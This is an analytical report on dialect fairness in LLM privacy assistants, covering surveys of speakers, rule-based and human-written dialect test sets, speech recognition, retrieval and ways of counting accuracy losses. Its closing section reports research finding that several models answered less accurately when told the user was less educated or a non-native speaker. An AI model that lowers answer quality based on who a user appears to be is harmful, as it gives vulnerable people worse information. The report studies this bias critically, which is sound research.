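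The survey is a limited guide to other groups. Blaschke and colleagues recruited through social media, mailing lists and heritage societies, and 115 of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding them barely changed the ranking of the tools. Region made more difference, with 87% of Swiss respondents, whose dialects have high prestige, wanting virtual assistants that understand dialect. AAE speakers face a stigma that Swiss German speakers don't, so the German percentages can't simply be applied to them.

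Evidence from Black Americans is similar, although the samples are smaller. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black American users of AI writing tools and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants said it was hurtful and alienating when the tools failed to recognise common names and expressions in AAE and tried to correct them. They were also uncomfortable when a tool tried to imitate AAE, because it seemed to be making assumptions about them. Many still valued the tools for making their writing more professional. The researchers recruited partly through the lead author's social networks, and ten of the 13 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the interviews can show how people react but not how common each reaction is.

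An assistant that mishears a spoken question can fail before the language model starts to look for an answer. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues reviewed 44 publications on fairness in speech recognition and related tools for AAE speakers and other linguistically diverse communities.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), citing Sandoval and colleagues (2025), argues that a variety's speakers should decide whether a model replies in it. Speakers don't all make the same choice. In one survey, 104 Black Americans chose whether each of seven kinds of software should always use African American English (AAE), always use mainstream US English, detect and match the user's variety, or let the user switch. For email autocomplete, 72 wanted mainstream English always. For a household assistant, only 27 did, while 20 wanted AAE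 always, 32 wanted a switch and 15 wanted automatic matching.

The customer service chatbot in that survey is probably the closest to a privacy assistant. For this chatbot, 43 participants chose Mainstream English, more than chose any other single option. But 50, nearly half, wanted AAE in some form: 12 always, 22 through a switch and 16 through automatic matching. The other 11 had no preference. A designer who looked only at the most popular choice would miss the demand for AAE.

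People who want dialect in answers may want a restrained form of it. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian English, compared pairs of replies, one in dialect as a user might write it and the other in dialect adapted for an assistant. They preferred the assistant's style in 80.65% of cases and the user's style in 4.23%. In comments on the Indian English replies, speakers praised the assistant's style for avoiding filler words and keeping its grammar clear. Since both replies were in dialect, the comparison doesn't show how many of these speakers would have chosen standard English.

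Habit may also influence which language people ask for. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) reports that 42 multilingual students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, generally preferred Papiamentu with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI. These are separate languages rather than dialects of one, but in any such survey people may ask for the language or dialect in which AI currently works best, or the one that others have taught them to regard as professional. Their wishes could change as the systems improve, so designers would need to ask again from time to time.

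The studies support a system that understands questions in dialect, answers in the standard variety by default and lets the user choose otherwise. The system of Klisura and colleagues mostly fits this description, since it takes a question in dialect and works from a standard English version. But this is a coincidence, because nobody had asked its intended users what they wanted. The system also requires someone to specify the user's dialect, and guessing it from the user's writing might cause the same discomfort that Basoah and colleagues found among users of writing tools. Showing users the translated question before answering would at least let them correct a misunderstanding.

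### What the principle can justify

Human-centred design gives designers good reason to find out who will use a privacy assistant, recruit speakers of the relevant language varieties, test the system with them and revise it. It can also justify a list of user needs, such as being understood without having to rephrase. And it can reveal omissions, such as a description of a dialect that none of its speakers has checked.

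The six principles of human-centred design don't specify which measure of fairness to use. Klisura and colleagues aim to minimise the difference between the best-scoring and worst-scoring language varieties while maintaining average accuracy, but the principles don't favour that goal over a high minimum score for every variety.

The standard gives an example of a measurable objective: 90% of the intended users of a phone system should be able to divert a call to voicemail. Suppose a privacy assistant has the same target and 1,000 users, 80 of whom speak AAE. It would meet the target if it failed 8 AAE speakers and 92 others, which is 10% of each group, but also if it failed all 80 AAE speakers and only 20 others. The standard's concern for accessibility, which means serving people with the widest range of needs and characteristics, counts against the second outcome. However, the standard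 doesn't specify how much average accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

When users' requirements conflict, the Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends that designers resolve the conflict and document their reasons and the weight they gave each factor, but it leaves the choice of weights to them. In a participatory project, the affected groups would help set the weights. The result would depend on who took part, and speakers of AAE and of Welsh English might each favour the formula that did most for their own variety. The surveys are little help here because they covered how people want a system to talk to them, not whether they would accept lower overall accuracy in return for a smaller gap between groups.

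## How groups are chosen and test questions written

Testing whether a privacy assistant serves different groups equally well requires a list of groups and a set of questions for each. Klisura and colleagues compared varieties of English rather than groups of people, and they used a program to write the dialect questions. Both choices make it harder to tell whom the measured gaps affect.

### Language varieties and groups of people

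A language variety is a poor stand-in for a demographic group. According to Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, roughly 80% of African Americans speak AAE. Many of them may write something closer to SAE, especially when they address a company or a machine.

Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly in SAE and 70% of the same questions in AAE. A person who writes a quarter of her questions in AAE gets correct answers 77.5% of the time, 2.5 percentage points less than someone who always writes in SAE. If half of a city's Black residents write as she does and the other half always use SAE, the average loss for Black residents is 1.25 points. A person who writes only in AAE would lose 10 points, which the group average would not show.

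Researchers also have to decide who counts as a speaker. For *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) gave online workers a short quiz about which sentences were grammatical in the dialect they claimed to speak, and accepted those whose answers fitted published descriptions of it. Lin and colleagues didn't want to treat AAE as uniform, so they accepted anyone who identified as a proficient speaker and had the speakers check one another's work. A quiz keeps out people who don't speak the dialect, but it may also exclude real speakers whose AAE differs from the published descriptions. Self-identification includes those speakers but may let in people who don't speak AAE. Researchers usually can't ask the writers of tweets which variety they speak, so they have to infer it.

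Questions about a group are different from questions the group asks. "Which Jamaican sprinters won Olympic gold in 2016?" is about Jamaicans, but anyone might ask it, in any language variety. When DeepMind introduced its chatbot Sparrow in 2022, its researchers tested whether Sparrow answered questions about different demographic groups equally well, but acknowledged that this isn't the same as being equally useful to those groups. A system could pass such a test and still misinterpret a Jamaican user's question.

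### The lowest-scoring varieties

Klisura and colleagues used all the varieties that the rewriting program supports. They reported the five with the lowest average scores in their main results and put the full list in an appendix. They didn't choose varieties by how much data practices harm the speakers. Two of the five, Welsh English and the dialect of Southwest England, are spoken by mostly white populations in Britain.

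Without worked examples, GPT-4o-mini's lowest PrivacyQA score was 0.301, for the Southwest England dialect. Its next lowest was 0.312, for Welsh English. It scored 0.348 for African American English (AAE) and 0.379 for Chicano English, a Mexican American variety. A company that used these scores to decide which users to help first would start with speakers of the Southwest England dialect and Welsh English.

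The lowest-scoring variety depends on the model and the dataset. These are the scores without worked examples:

| Model and dataset | Lowest-scoring variety | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, PrivacyQA | Southwest England (0.301) | 0.348 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o-mini, PolicyQA | Black South African English (0.311) | 0.325 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PrivacyQA | Aboriginal English (0.325) | 0.376 | 0.469 |
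| Llama 3.1 8B, PolicyQA | Indian South African English (0.207) | 0.269 | 0.310 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version), PrivacyQA | Rural AAE (0.510) | 0.539 | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version), PolicyQA | Irish English (0.403) | 0.438 | 0.455 |

In all six tests, a different variety scored lowest. Rural AAE, which the researchers treat as a separate variety, scored lowest in one test, but AAE itself never did. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher on PrivacyQA with AAE than with SAE. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. For example, DeepSeek-R1's PrivacyQA score for Southwest England was only 0.002 above its lowest.

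No one in Southwest England wrote or checked the questions, so the low scores may partly reflect the way the program rewrites English. It is too early to conclude that people there are badly served.

### Rule-based rewriting

Ziems and colleagues built the program, Multi-VALUE, to turn Standard American English into 50 varieties of English. Its rules come from an atlas of English grammar by 87 linguists, who drew largely on interviews with native speakers. The atlas describes 235 grammatical features across 75 varieties, and Multi-VALUE has rules for 189 of those features. The program doesn't cover creoles, which have their own vocabulary, so its Jamaican questions don't match the description of Patois in Klisura and colleagues' prompt.

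Multi-VALUE first parses a sentence, labelling each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. It then searches for patterns that its rules can change. The chance that it applies a rule depends on how common the atlas says the feature is in the target variety:

- 100% if the feature is obligatory;
- 60% if it is neither pervasive nor rare;
- 30% if it is rare;
- zero if it is absent, or if the atlas has no information.

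One rule produces a construction from Colloquial Singapore English. Given the sentence "John was scolded by his boss", the program takes these steps:

1. It identifies "John" as the person on the receiving end and "his boss" as the person who did the scolding.
2. It keeps "John" at the start and puts "give" after it.
3. It adds "his boss".
4. It adds the main verb in its basic form, "scold".

The result is "John give his boss scold". The program makes this change every time for Colloquial Singapore English, where the construction is pervasive. It does so 30% of the time for Philippine English, where the construction is rare, and never for British and American varieties.

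Several of Multi-VALUE's rules can apply to the same privacy question. The AAE question on the poster by Bernaga, Klisura and colleagues is "might will y'all sell my informations?", and its changes match three of the rules. One stacks auxiliary verbs, as in "might could", another replaces "you" with "y'all", and a third adds a plural ending to nouns like "furniture". Some English speakers use each of these features, but probably very few would use all three in one short question.

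Two runs on the same question can produce quite different tests because the program applies rules at random. Suppose three rules fit a question and the program applies them independently, with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 30%. It will apply all three about 11% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3) and none of them about 11% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7).

Some of the converted questions are hard to recognise as English that anyone speaks. Ziems and colleagues illustrate their checking procedure with "What was it called?", which becomes "What-all have been it called?" Klisura and colleagues print the African American English (AAE) question "what information it is access to that collaborators?", which their system interpreted as "What information do the collaborators have access to?" A model that fails on such a question might have no trouble with real AAE.

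Ziems and colleagues checked their rules by showing 72 people a total of 19,000 sentence pairs and asking them to mark any change that was wrong in their own dialect. These people spoke only ten varieties of English between them. Twenty-nine spoke Chicano English and one spoke urban AAE. None spoke Welsh English, Jamaican English or the dialect of Southwest England. Speakers of other varieties checked 46 of the program's 73 rules for Southwest England, but a rule that is correct in Appalachian English, for example, may not be correct there.

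Of the 92 rules that speakers judged in at least five sentences, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. But errors accumulate when a question contains many changes. If a question has eight changes, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is only 66%. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the program's accuracy as judged by speakers was 82.7% for Chicano English but only 66.1% for Indian English, where it makes more changes.

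The speakers then corrected the faulty questions, and Ziems and colleagues compared the corrected text with the raw output. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 81.8 out of 100 on the Standard American English questions, 77.7 on the corrected Indian English and 76.1 on the raw output. The raw output therefore exaggerated the drop, which was 5.7 points instead of 4.1. For Chicano English, the corrected and raw scores were almost identical. Ziems and colleagues conclude that a model would score at least as well with real speakers as it does on the raw output.

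That conclusion depends on how the questions were corrected. Speakers saw only questions that the Multi-VALUE program had changed, and they suggested new wording where they found a mistake, so most questions kept the program's wording. The program also doesn't change vocabulary, because vocabulary differences are hard to capture in general rules. When people write in their own words, their writing may differ from Standard American English in ways that the corrected questions don't include.

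A language model can write the questions instead. For the *EnDive* test set (2025), GPT-4o rewrote standard English test items in five varieties of English, following three sample translations for each. The researchers preferred this method partly because Multi-VALUE's success rate varied across datasets and varieties.

But models have faults of their own, as Dunlap and McCoy (2026) show in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*. They asked models for tweets in AAE and compared the results with real ones. Llama 3 8B used the habitual "be" about four times in every 10,000 sentences, whereas people used it 44 times. In the experiment in which Black Americans rated continuations of interviews, GPT's text instead contained too many AAE features, so the direction of the error may depend on the model and the prompt. Dunlap and McCoy also had models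 invent interviews with African Americans, and these often featured poverty, gangs and absent fathers. Privacy questions from these models might reflect the same stereotypes instead of what Black users want to know.

### ReDial, a test set by AAE speakers

Lin and colleagues hired people to rewrite standard English prompts in African American English. Their test set, ReDial, contains 1,216 prompts, each in both dialects. The originals come from seven existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning, and all have known correct answers.

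Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote the prompts, and those with a background in computer science took the programming tasks. They could add filler words and restructure sentences, but they had to leave numbers, names, units and code unchanged. The researchers disabled copy and paste to discourage AI use. A second AAE speaker checked that each prompt sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that the essential information was still there. GPT-4o then compared the two versions, and the researchers reviewed any pair it flagged. In one maths problem, "How much money is John missing if he has $50" became "How much money John be missin' if he got $50".

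Between September and December 2024, the researchers tested 13 models. GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the prompts in standard English and 71.6% in AAE. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, dropped from 89.2% to 86.6%. The average across all 13 models dropped from 59.7% to 52.9%, and only Llama 3 8B had no statistically significant drop. These models are at least about two years old, so the figures don't show how large the gaps are today.

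About 80% of GPT-4o's drop comes from one of the seven sources, a set of 240 planning problems about how quickly someone could finish a series of steps. Its success rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2% on these problems, but by only about 3 points on the other six sources combined. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, the drop on the planning problems shrank to 10 points.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether rule-based text would produce the same results. They used Multi-VALUE's method to add AAE features to the standard English prompts at increasing density, then tested five models. Performance generally fell as the density rose. But even at full density, the drops were generally much smaller than those with the speakers' text, except for Phi-3 Mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters.

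This is the opposite of what Ziems and colleagues found for Indian English, most likely because of phrasing. ReDial's writers changed expressions as well as grammar, for instance replacing an instruction to "encode" an answer with "wrap it up". Lin and colleagues identified the words that best distinguished the two versions, including "up" and "gotta". The frequency of these words correlated more strongly with GPT-4o's failures (0.32 in absolute value) than the frequency of 12 well-known AAE words such as "finna" and "ain't" (0.26). A model's score on Multi-VALUE's text is therefore not a safe lower bound for its performance on AAE.

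Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the drop either. The researchers added typing errors to the standard English prompts until their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, was higher than that of the AAE prompts. The larger models still did worse on AAE.

Part of the drop may come from mistakes in rewriting the prompts. In one AAE prompt, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and then on Sunday he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie", which was apparently meant to say that he sold 15 boxes on Sunday. Lin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's wrong answer to faulty reasoning, but many readers would also find the two statements contradictory. In a logic puzzle, "All bears in zoos are not wild" became "All bears in zoos ain't considered wild", although an animal can be wild even if nobody considers it wild. A few such mistakes couldn't explain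 GPT-4o's drop of 11.6 points, but they matter more for o1, whose whole drop is about 32 prompts.

Other failures come from the prompt's instructions about the form of the answer and have little to do with the problem itself. One instruction in AAE told GPT-4o what to name a piece of code, but the model treated it as a general statement, so working code could fail the automatic test for having the wrong name. In a privacy assistant, the designer writes such instructions, so users wouldn't face this difficulty.

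Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each prompt in standard English before answering. This generally improved results for both AAE and standard English prompts, but AAE prompts with rephrasing still scored below standard English prompts without it. The models also produced more text, which makes each answer more expensive. The result suggests that translation may not fully close the gap in systems that rely on it, such as the one by Klisura and colleagues, though a short privacy question is presumably easier to translate than a paragraph of logic.

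ReDial's 13 writers didn't represent the full range of AAE speakers. The 11 who described their backgrounds were all between 23 and 35 and had a university degree, and nine of them were men. The writers also knew they were supposed to write in AAE, so they may have used more dialect than they would in their own questions.

### AAE in recorded conversation

Recordings show how often speakers use dialect features unprompted. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. People may shift towards standard English with a stranger, so the researchers used only interviews by African American interviewers who were close to the speaker. A linguist then marked five features: the habitual "be", the zero copula, negative concord, verbs without the final "-s" ("when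 he come down here") and singular verbs with plural subjects ("what they was doing").

Thirty-seven of the 100 excerpts contained none of the five AAE features. The linguist found 106 instances in 500 turns, counting each feature at most once per turn, so at least 394 turns, or 79%, had none. Some of those turns belonged to the interviewers, and some may have contained other features of AAE. Typed questions may also differ from speech. Still, the result suggests that a test with many AAE features in every question uses them more heavily than most speakers usually do.

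The November 2026 study also tested how well two 2025 models recognise the five features. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.91 when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, it scored at most 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored at most 0.65. Most of their errors were false alarms. A model that recognises AAE as well as Gemini did with reasoning could help researchers estimate how often people write to an assistant in AAE. However, the reference labels came from one linguist, and no AAE speaker checked them.

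The models were less successful at continuing the conversations. Only 5.0% to 7.5% of their turns contained any of the five features, compared with 14% of the speakers' turns, which is another reason not to rely on models to write test questions. De Timmerman and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of answers, so it remains unclear how much a small amount of dialect harms accuracy.

### Questions that only some groups ask

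ReDial and the dialect versions of PrivacyQA and PolicyQA use parallel questions, meaning the same question written in two or more language varieties. If the rewriting is good, any gap in scores must come from the wording. But using parallel questions means assuming that every group asks the same things. Ravichander and colleagues collected the PrivacyQA questions from American online workers, so the AAE version of a question still reflects what one of those workers wanted to know.

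Different groups may have different worries. An immigrant may want to know whether an app gives her location to the immigration authorities, while someone who shares a phone with relatives may care more about who can read her messages. Suppose a system correctly answers 80% of questions about security but only 50% of questions about government access, in every variety of English. A group that asks about security 90% of the time and government access 10% of the time gets correct answers to 77% of its questions. A group that divides its questions equally between the two subjects gets correct answers to 65%. A test with parallel questions would not show this 12-point gap.

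To find such a gap, researchers could recruit speakers of several varieties and have them write their own questions for an imaginary assistant, as the PrivacyQA workers did. People fluent in both varieties could then rewrite each question in SAE. The difference in score between a question and its SAE version would show the effect of wording, and the difference between groups on the SAE versions would show the effect of what they ask. The answers would take the most work, because legal experts would have to mark the correct passages for every new question, and in the PrivacyQA sample they disagreed about a quarter of the time.

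## What happens to a question asked in a nonstandard variety

A privacy assistant can mishandle a question at several stages. If the user speaks the question, a program turns the sound into text. The language model then interprets the text, and many systems also search the policy for a relevant passage. Finally, the model writes an answer or declines to. The PrivacyQA test by Klisura and colleagues gives the model a typed question and one policy sentence at a time, so it covers only part of this process. Other researchers have measured losses at the remaining stages, though mostly in older models.

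### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) studied how these errors affect answers in *SD-QA*. They recorded 255 people reading questions aloud in five languages and 24 dialects, 11 of them varieties of English. Google's speech recognition transcribed the recordings, and a system built on BERT answered the transcribed questions.

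Google's model for American English had a word error rate of 9.0% for speakers from the southeastern United States and 14.0% for speakers from northern India. Google's Kenyan model reduced the error rate for Kenyan speakers from 13.7% to 11.0%, but its Indian model raised the rate for northern Indian speakers to 17.3%.

These differences had a fairly small effect on the answers. With the original typed questions, the system's F1 was 37.3 out of 100. With transcripts from the American model, it averaged 33.3, and the 11 varieties ranged from 32.3 to 34.9. Speaking instead of typing lowered F1 by an average of 4.0 points, more than the 2.6-point gap between the best-served and worst-served varieties. The pattern was similar in Kiswahili, but the drop from typed questions was larger. F1 was 57.1 with typed questions, 44.1 for Kenyan speakers and 42.3 for Tanzanian speakers. The two groups differed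 by only 1.8 points, although the word error rate was roughly ten points higher for Tanzanian speakers. Presumably the system can still answer many questions when the transcript has a wrong article or verb ending, but a wrong name can make a question unanswerable.

The speakers in SD-QA all read the same fixed questions, so the test measures the effect of accent but not of dialect grammar. Accuracy might drop further for an AAE speaker who asked "What they was doing?" in her own words. People also speak differently when they read aloud, as Faisal and colleagues acknowledge.

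Newer systems seem less sensitive to accent. *AuRA* (2026) describes a model that processes speech without transcribing it first. On spoken questions from SD-QA, the model scored about 48% to 49% for every regional accent. These scores are nearly equal, but they also mean that speakers with every accent got a wrong answer about half the time.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got between 80% and 82% of the English questions right with American, British and Indian accents, in male and female voices. Each combination of accent and voice had 400 questions, so a difference of two percentage points is eight questions. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 4.5 points. However, another Gemini model generated the voices, and artificial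 speech with an Indian accent may be easier to recognise than the speech of a real person on a bad phone line.

A spoken question in dialect can fail for the same reasons as a typed one, so better speech recognition doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) divided each model's score on dialect by its score on standard Japanese. Speech models tended to have higher ratios when the text models they were built on did too.

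### Reading the question

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, measured the loss on typed questions in six varieties of English. They took questions from three existing tests, BoolQ (yes/no questions from Google users), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects from accounting to religion). They rewrote the questions with Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program that Klisura and colleagues also used, and left the answer options and any supporting text in standard English. BoolQ is the closest of the three to a privacy assistant's work, because the model reads a passage and answers a question about it.

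They tested three models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The rows for the six varieties include only questions that the program managed to change.

| Variety | Gemma: BoolQ | Gemma: SciQ | Gemma: MMLU | Mistral: BoolQ | Mistral: SciQ | Mistral: MMLU | GPT: BoolQ | GPT: SciQ | GPT: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
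| SAE | 71.3 | 94.3 | 34.1 | 85.4 | 96.6 | 61.3 | 87.7 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| Chicano | 72.0 | 93.8 | 32.9 | 84.5 | 96.6 | 56.9 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 65.4 |
| Appalachian | 70.9 | 93.4 | 34.9 | 83.2 | 96.5 | 59.6 | 85.7 | 97.2 | 68.7 |
| Southern | 69.2 | 93.5 | 34.0 | 83.3 | 96.3 | 59.5 | 85.8 | 97.2 | 69.8 |
| AAE | 67.7 | 93.3 | 34.2 | 82.6 | 96.1 | 59.5 | 85.8 | 97.0 | 69.2 |
| Indian | 68.1 | 92.7 | 34.7 | 81.2 | 95.8 | 59.4 | 85.4 | 96.5 | 68.8 |
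| Singaporean | 66.5 | 91.7 | 34.1 | 79.8 | 94.7 | 58.5 | 84.6 | 96.1 | 68.7 |

Most losses are between zero and five percentage points. Singaporean English, whose grammar differs most from SAE, has the largest losses on BoolQ and SciQ. Gemma loses almost nothing on MMLU, but only because its SAE score of 34.1% was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Two ways to count the same loss

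The study's abstract reports a drop in accuracy of up to 20%, far more than any loss in the table. Pan and colleagues calculated that figure using only the questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE. For GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ in AAE, the loss is 1.9 points in the table and 5.0 points when only those questions are counted.

The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. The program changed 9,077 BoolQ questions into AAE, and GPT-4o-mini had answered 7,962 of them correctly in SAE. It lost 5.0% of those, or about 398. Its accuracy in AAE was 85.8%, or about 7,788 correct answers, so it must also have gained about 224 questions that it had got wrong in SAE:

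| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in SAE | 7,564 | 398 | 7,962 |
| Wrong in SAE | 224 | 891 | 1,115 |
| Total | 7,788 | 1,289 | 9,077 |

The net loss subtracts the gains from the losses and divides by all the questions:

(398 − 224) / 9,077 = 1.9%

The one-sided loss ignores the gains and divides by the questions answered correctly in SAE:

398 / 7,962 = 5.0%

The 398 lost questions are 4.4% of all questions and the 224 gained are 2.5%, a net loss of 1.9%. The one-sided figure is slightly higher than 4.4% because its denominator is smaller.

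A person who asked all 9,077 questions in AAE would get about two fewer correct answers per hundred than if she had asked them in SAE. The 5.0% figure is the risk that the model gets a question wrong in AAE when it gets the same question right in SAE. Pan and colleagues prefer this figure because it covers only questions the model is clearly able to answer. A wrong answer also matters to the person who receives it, even if AAE wording improves the answer to someone else's question.

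However, the 5.0% figure can't show that AAE speakers get worse service overall, because any rewording changes some answers and this figure counts only the changes for the worse. There is also a loss in the other direction. Of the 7,788 questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in AAE, it got 224, or 2.9%, wrong in SAE. The fair comparison is between 5.0% and 2.9%. AAE speakers are still at a disadvantage. The model answered 398 questions correctly only in SAE and 224 only in AAE, a difference much too large to be chance.

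Gemma's results on MMLU in Singaporean English are the extreme case. Its accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties, so the net loss was zero, but the one-sided loss was 21.6%. Gemma was often guessing, and rewording the questions changed some of its guesses.

A second problem affects the net losses. Pan and colleagues compared the changed questions in each variety with nearly the whole test in SAE. For Chicano English, the program changed only 6,772 MMLU questions, and these were harder than average. GPT-4o-mini got 66.5% of them right in SAE, compared with 71.5% of the whole set. The apparent loss of 6.1 points, the largest net loss in the study, shrinks to 1.1 when both scores cover the same questions. These are GPT-4o-mini's losses on MMLU by all three methods, in percentage points:

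| Variety | Changed questions against nearly all SAE questions | Same questions in both varieties | Only questions right in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 6.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Appalachian | 2.8 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Southern | 1.7 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| AAE | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| Indian | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Singaporean | 2.8 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

Chicano English has the largest loss in the first column but the smallest in the other two, so a company that relied on the first column would start by improving its system for the variety that needed improvement least.

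### The effect of single grammatical rules

Pan and colleagues also applied grammatical rules one at a time and found three that particularly hurt performance. The first, existential "it", replaces "there" with "it". GPT-4o-mini correctly answered no to "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", but answered yes when the question began "is it a difference". The second rule drops the copula before a noun, as in "Alpha emission a type of what?" The third replaces "you" with "y'all". The model correctly answered no to "can you drive with a beer in texas", but answered yes to the version with "y'all".

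On the questions it affects, each of these rules accounts for at least 45% of the loss caused by the variety's full set of rules. For AAE, Appalachian and Southern English, the share is between 64% and 85%. This suggests that developers could recover much of this loss by training models on a few constructions, several of which occur in more than one variety.

The shares are easy to misread because they apply only to questions that a rule can change, and existential "it" fits only 1,629 of about 32,700 questions. They also come from the one-sided count, so they include answers that almost any rewording might have changed. In the net count, the losses are statistically significant but modest: existential "it" lowers accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions it affects, "y'all" by 1.3 and the dropped copula by 1.0.

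Rules applied together can also cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. On 4,452 questions that allowed three common Singaporean rules, the losses from applying each rule alone add up to 1.2 points, but the loss from applying all three at once was 2.0 points. How much any rule matters to a privacy assistant depends on how people phrase privacy questions. For example, the program could change "you" to "y'all" in the PolicyQA question "Will you use my contact information?", and questions addressed to a company probably contain "you" more often than science exam questions do.

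### Why dialect text is harder for models

Language models learn by predicting text, and they predict AAE less well than SAE. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models the reasoning problems from ReDial, the test set that AAE speakers wrote. On average, the models gave each piece of the AAE text a little over half the probability they gave each piece of the SAE text.

One suspected cause is the way models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a set of AAE tweets paired with SAE versions, the AAE text had 0.07 more tokens per word. Yang tested this by making nine models process the problems one character at a time, which removes the difference in splitting. The accuracy gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so the splitting can't be the main cause.

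Other kinds of unfamiliar text reduce accuracy less than AAE does. In Yang's comparison, AAE reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character changes and translation into other languages reduced it by at most 1.2. Lin and colleagues got a consistent result with typing errors.

The loss can be larger in small models. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and on a version of GLUE with AAE grammar. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4 on the original and 56.1 on the AAE version. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B lost about ten points each. A company that runs a small model on users' phones to protect their privacy might therefore serve AAE speakers worse than one that uses a large model.

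*Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) compares 19 models on nine dialects of Bengali. The models generally did worse the further a dialect was from the standard language, with Tangail the easiest and Chittagong the hardest, and larger models weren't always more robust.

### Finding the passage

Many assistants search a long policy for a few relevant passages and give only those to the language model. If the search misses the right passage, even a perfect model can't answer. Faisal and colleagues measured this step separately. Their system chose passages with an F1 of 53.4 for typed English questions and an average of 51.0 for transcripts from the American speech model, a smaller drop than in the final answers.

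Modern search programs often use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program compares the question's embedding *x* with each passage's embedding *y* by their cosine similarity:

sim(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If a question's embedding barely changes when the user switches to African American English (AAE), the search should return mostly the same passages.

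Yang measured that change with EmbeddingGemma, a small embedding model from Google. Questions that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in five dialects had similarities above 0.98 with the originals. Tweets by AAE speakers had a similarity of 0.92 with human-written SAE versions, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Speakers' own writing therefore changed the embeddings more than the rule-based rewrites did. A search program would probably still find the right general subject.

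It may not find the right passage, though, because many passages in a policy resemble one another. For example, one paragraph may describe sharing location data with advertisers and another may describe sharing it with mapping services. Their scores for a question may differ by only 0.01, so a small shift in the question's embedding could reverse their order. Yang didn't test searches. Researchers could test a privacy assistant's searches by counting how often the correct passage comes first for the SAE and AAE versions of each question.

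### Composing the answer

A model can interpret a question correctly and still write a worse answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 versions of real users' requests for writing help, varying how fluent the English was, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The answers reflected the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, though not their misspellings. The least fluent requests also got substantially worse answers overall.

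This result concerns non-native English and may not carry over to AAE, whose speakers are fluent in their own variety. An answer about a privacy policy also has less room to vary than an essay, because it has to follow the policy. Answering a simply worded question with a simpler explanation may even help the user, provided the answer doesn't leave out an exception that matters to them.

Painter and colleagues say that current models can understand many varieties but are likely to reply in a standard English that leans towards American usage. In the conversations that De Timmerman and colleagues studied, the model that was best at recognising AAE grammar used the least AAE in its replies. Recognising a variety and writing in it therefore require separate tests, although replies in standard English may suit many users of a privacy assistant.

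### Refusals and tone

An assistant may also treat people differently because of who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ. They placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin, and compared the results with a control that had no biography.

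On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions the pattern was weaker, and GPT-4's small drops for less educated users weren't statistically significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Country mattered mostly in combination with education. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were essentially as accurate for Iranians and Chinese as for Americans. Claude was significantly less accurate for Iranians, but it scored above the control for American men and for Chinese users of both sexes. When the biographies described people with little education, accuracy fell for users from all three countries in most of the tests.

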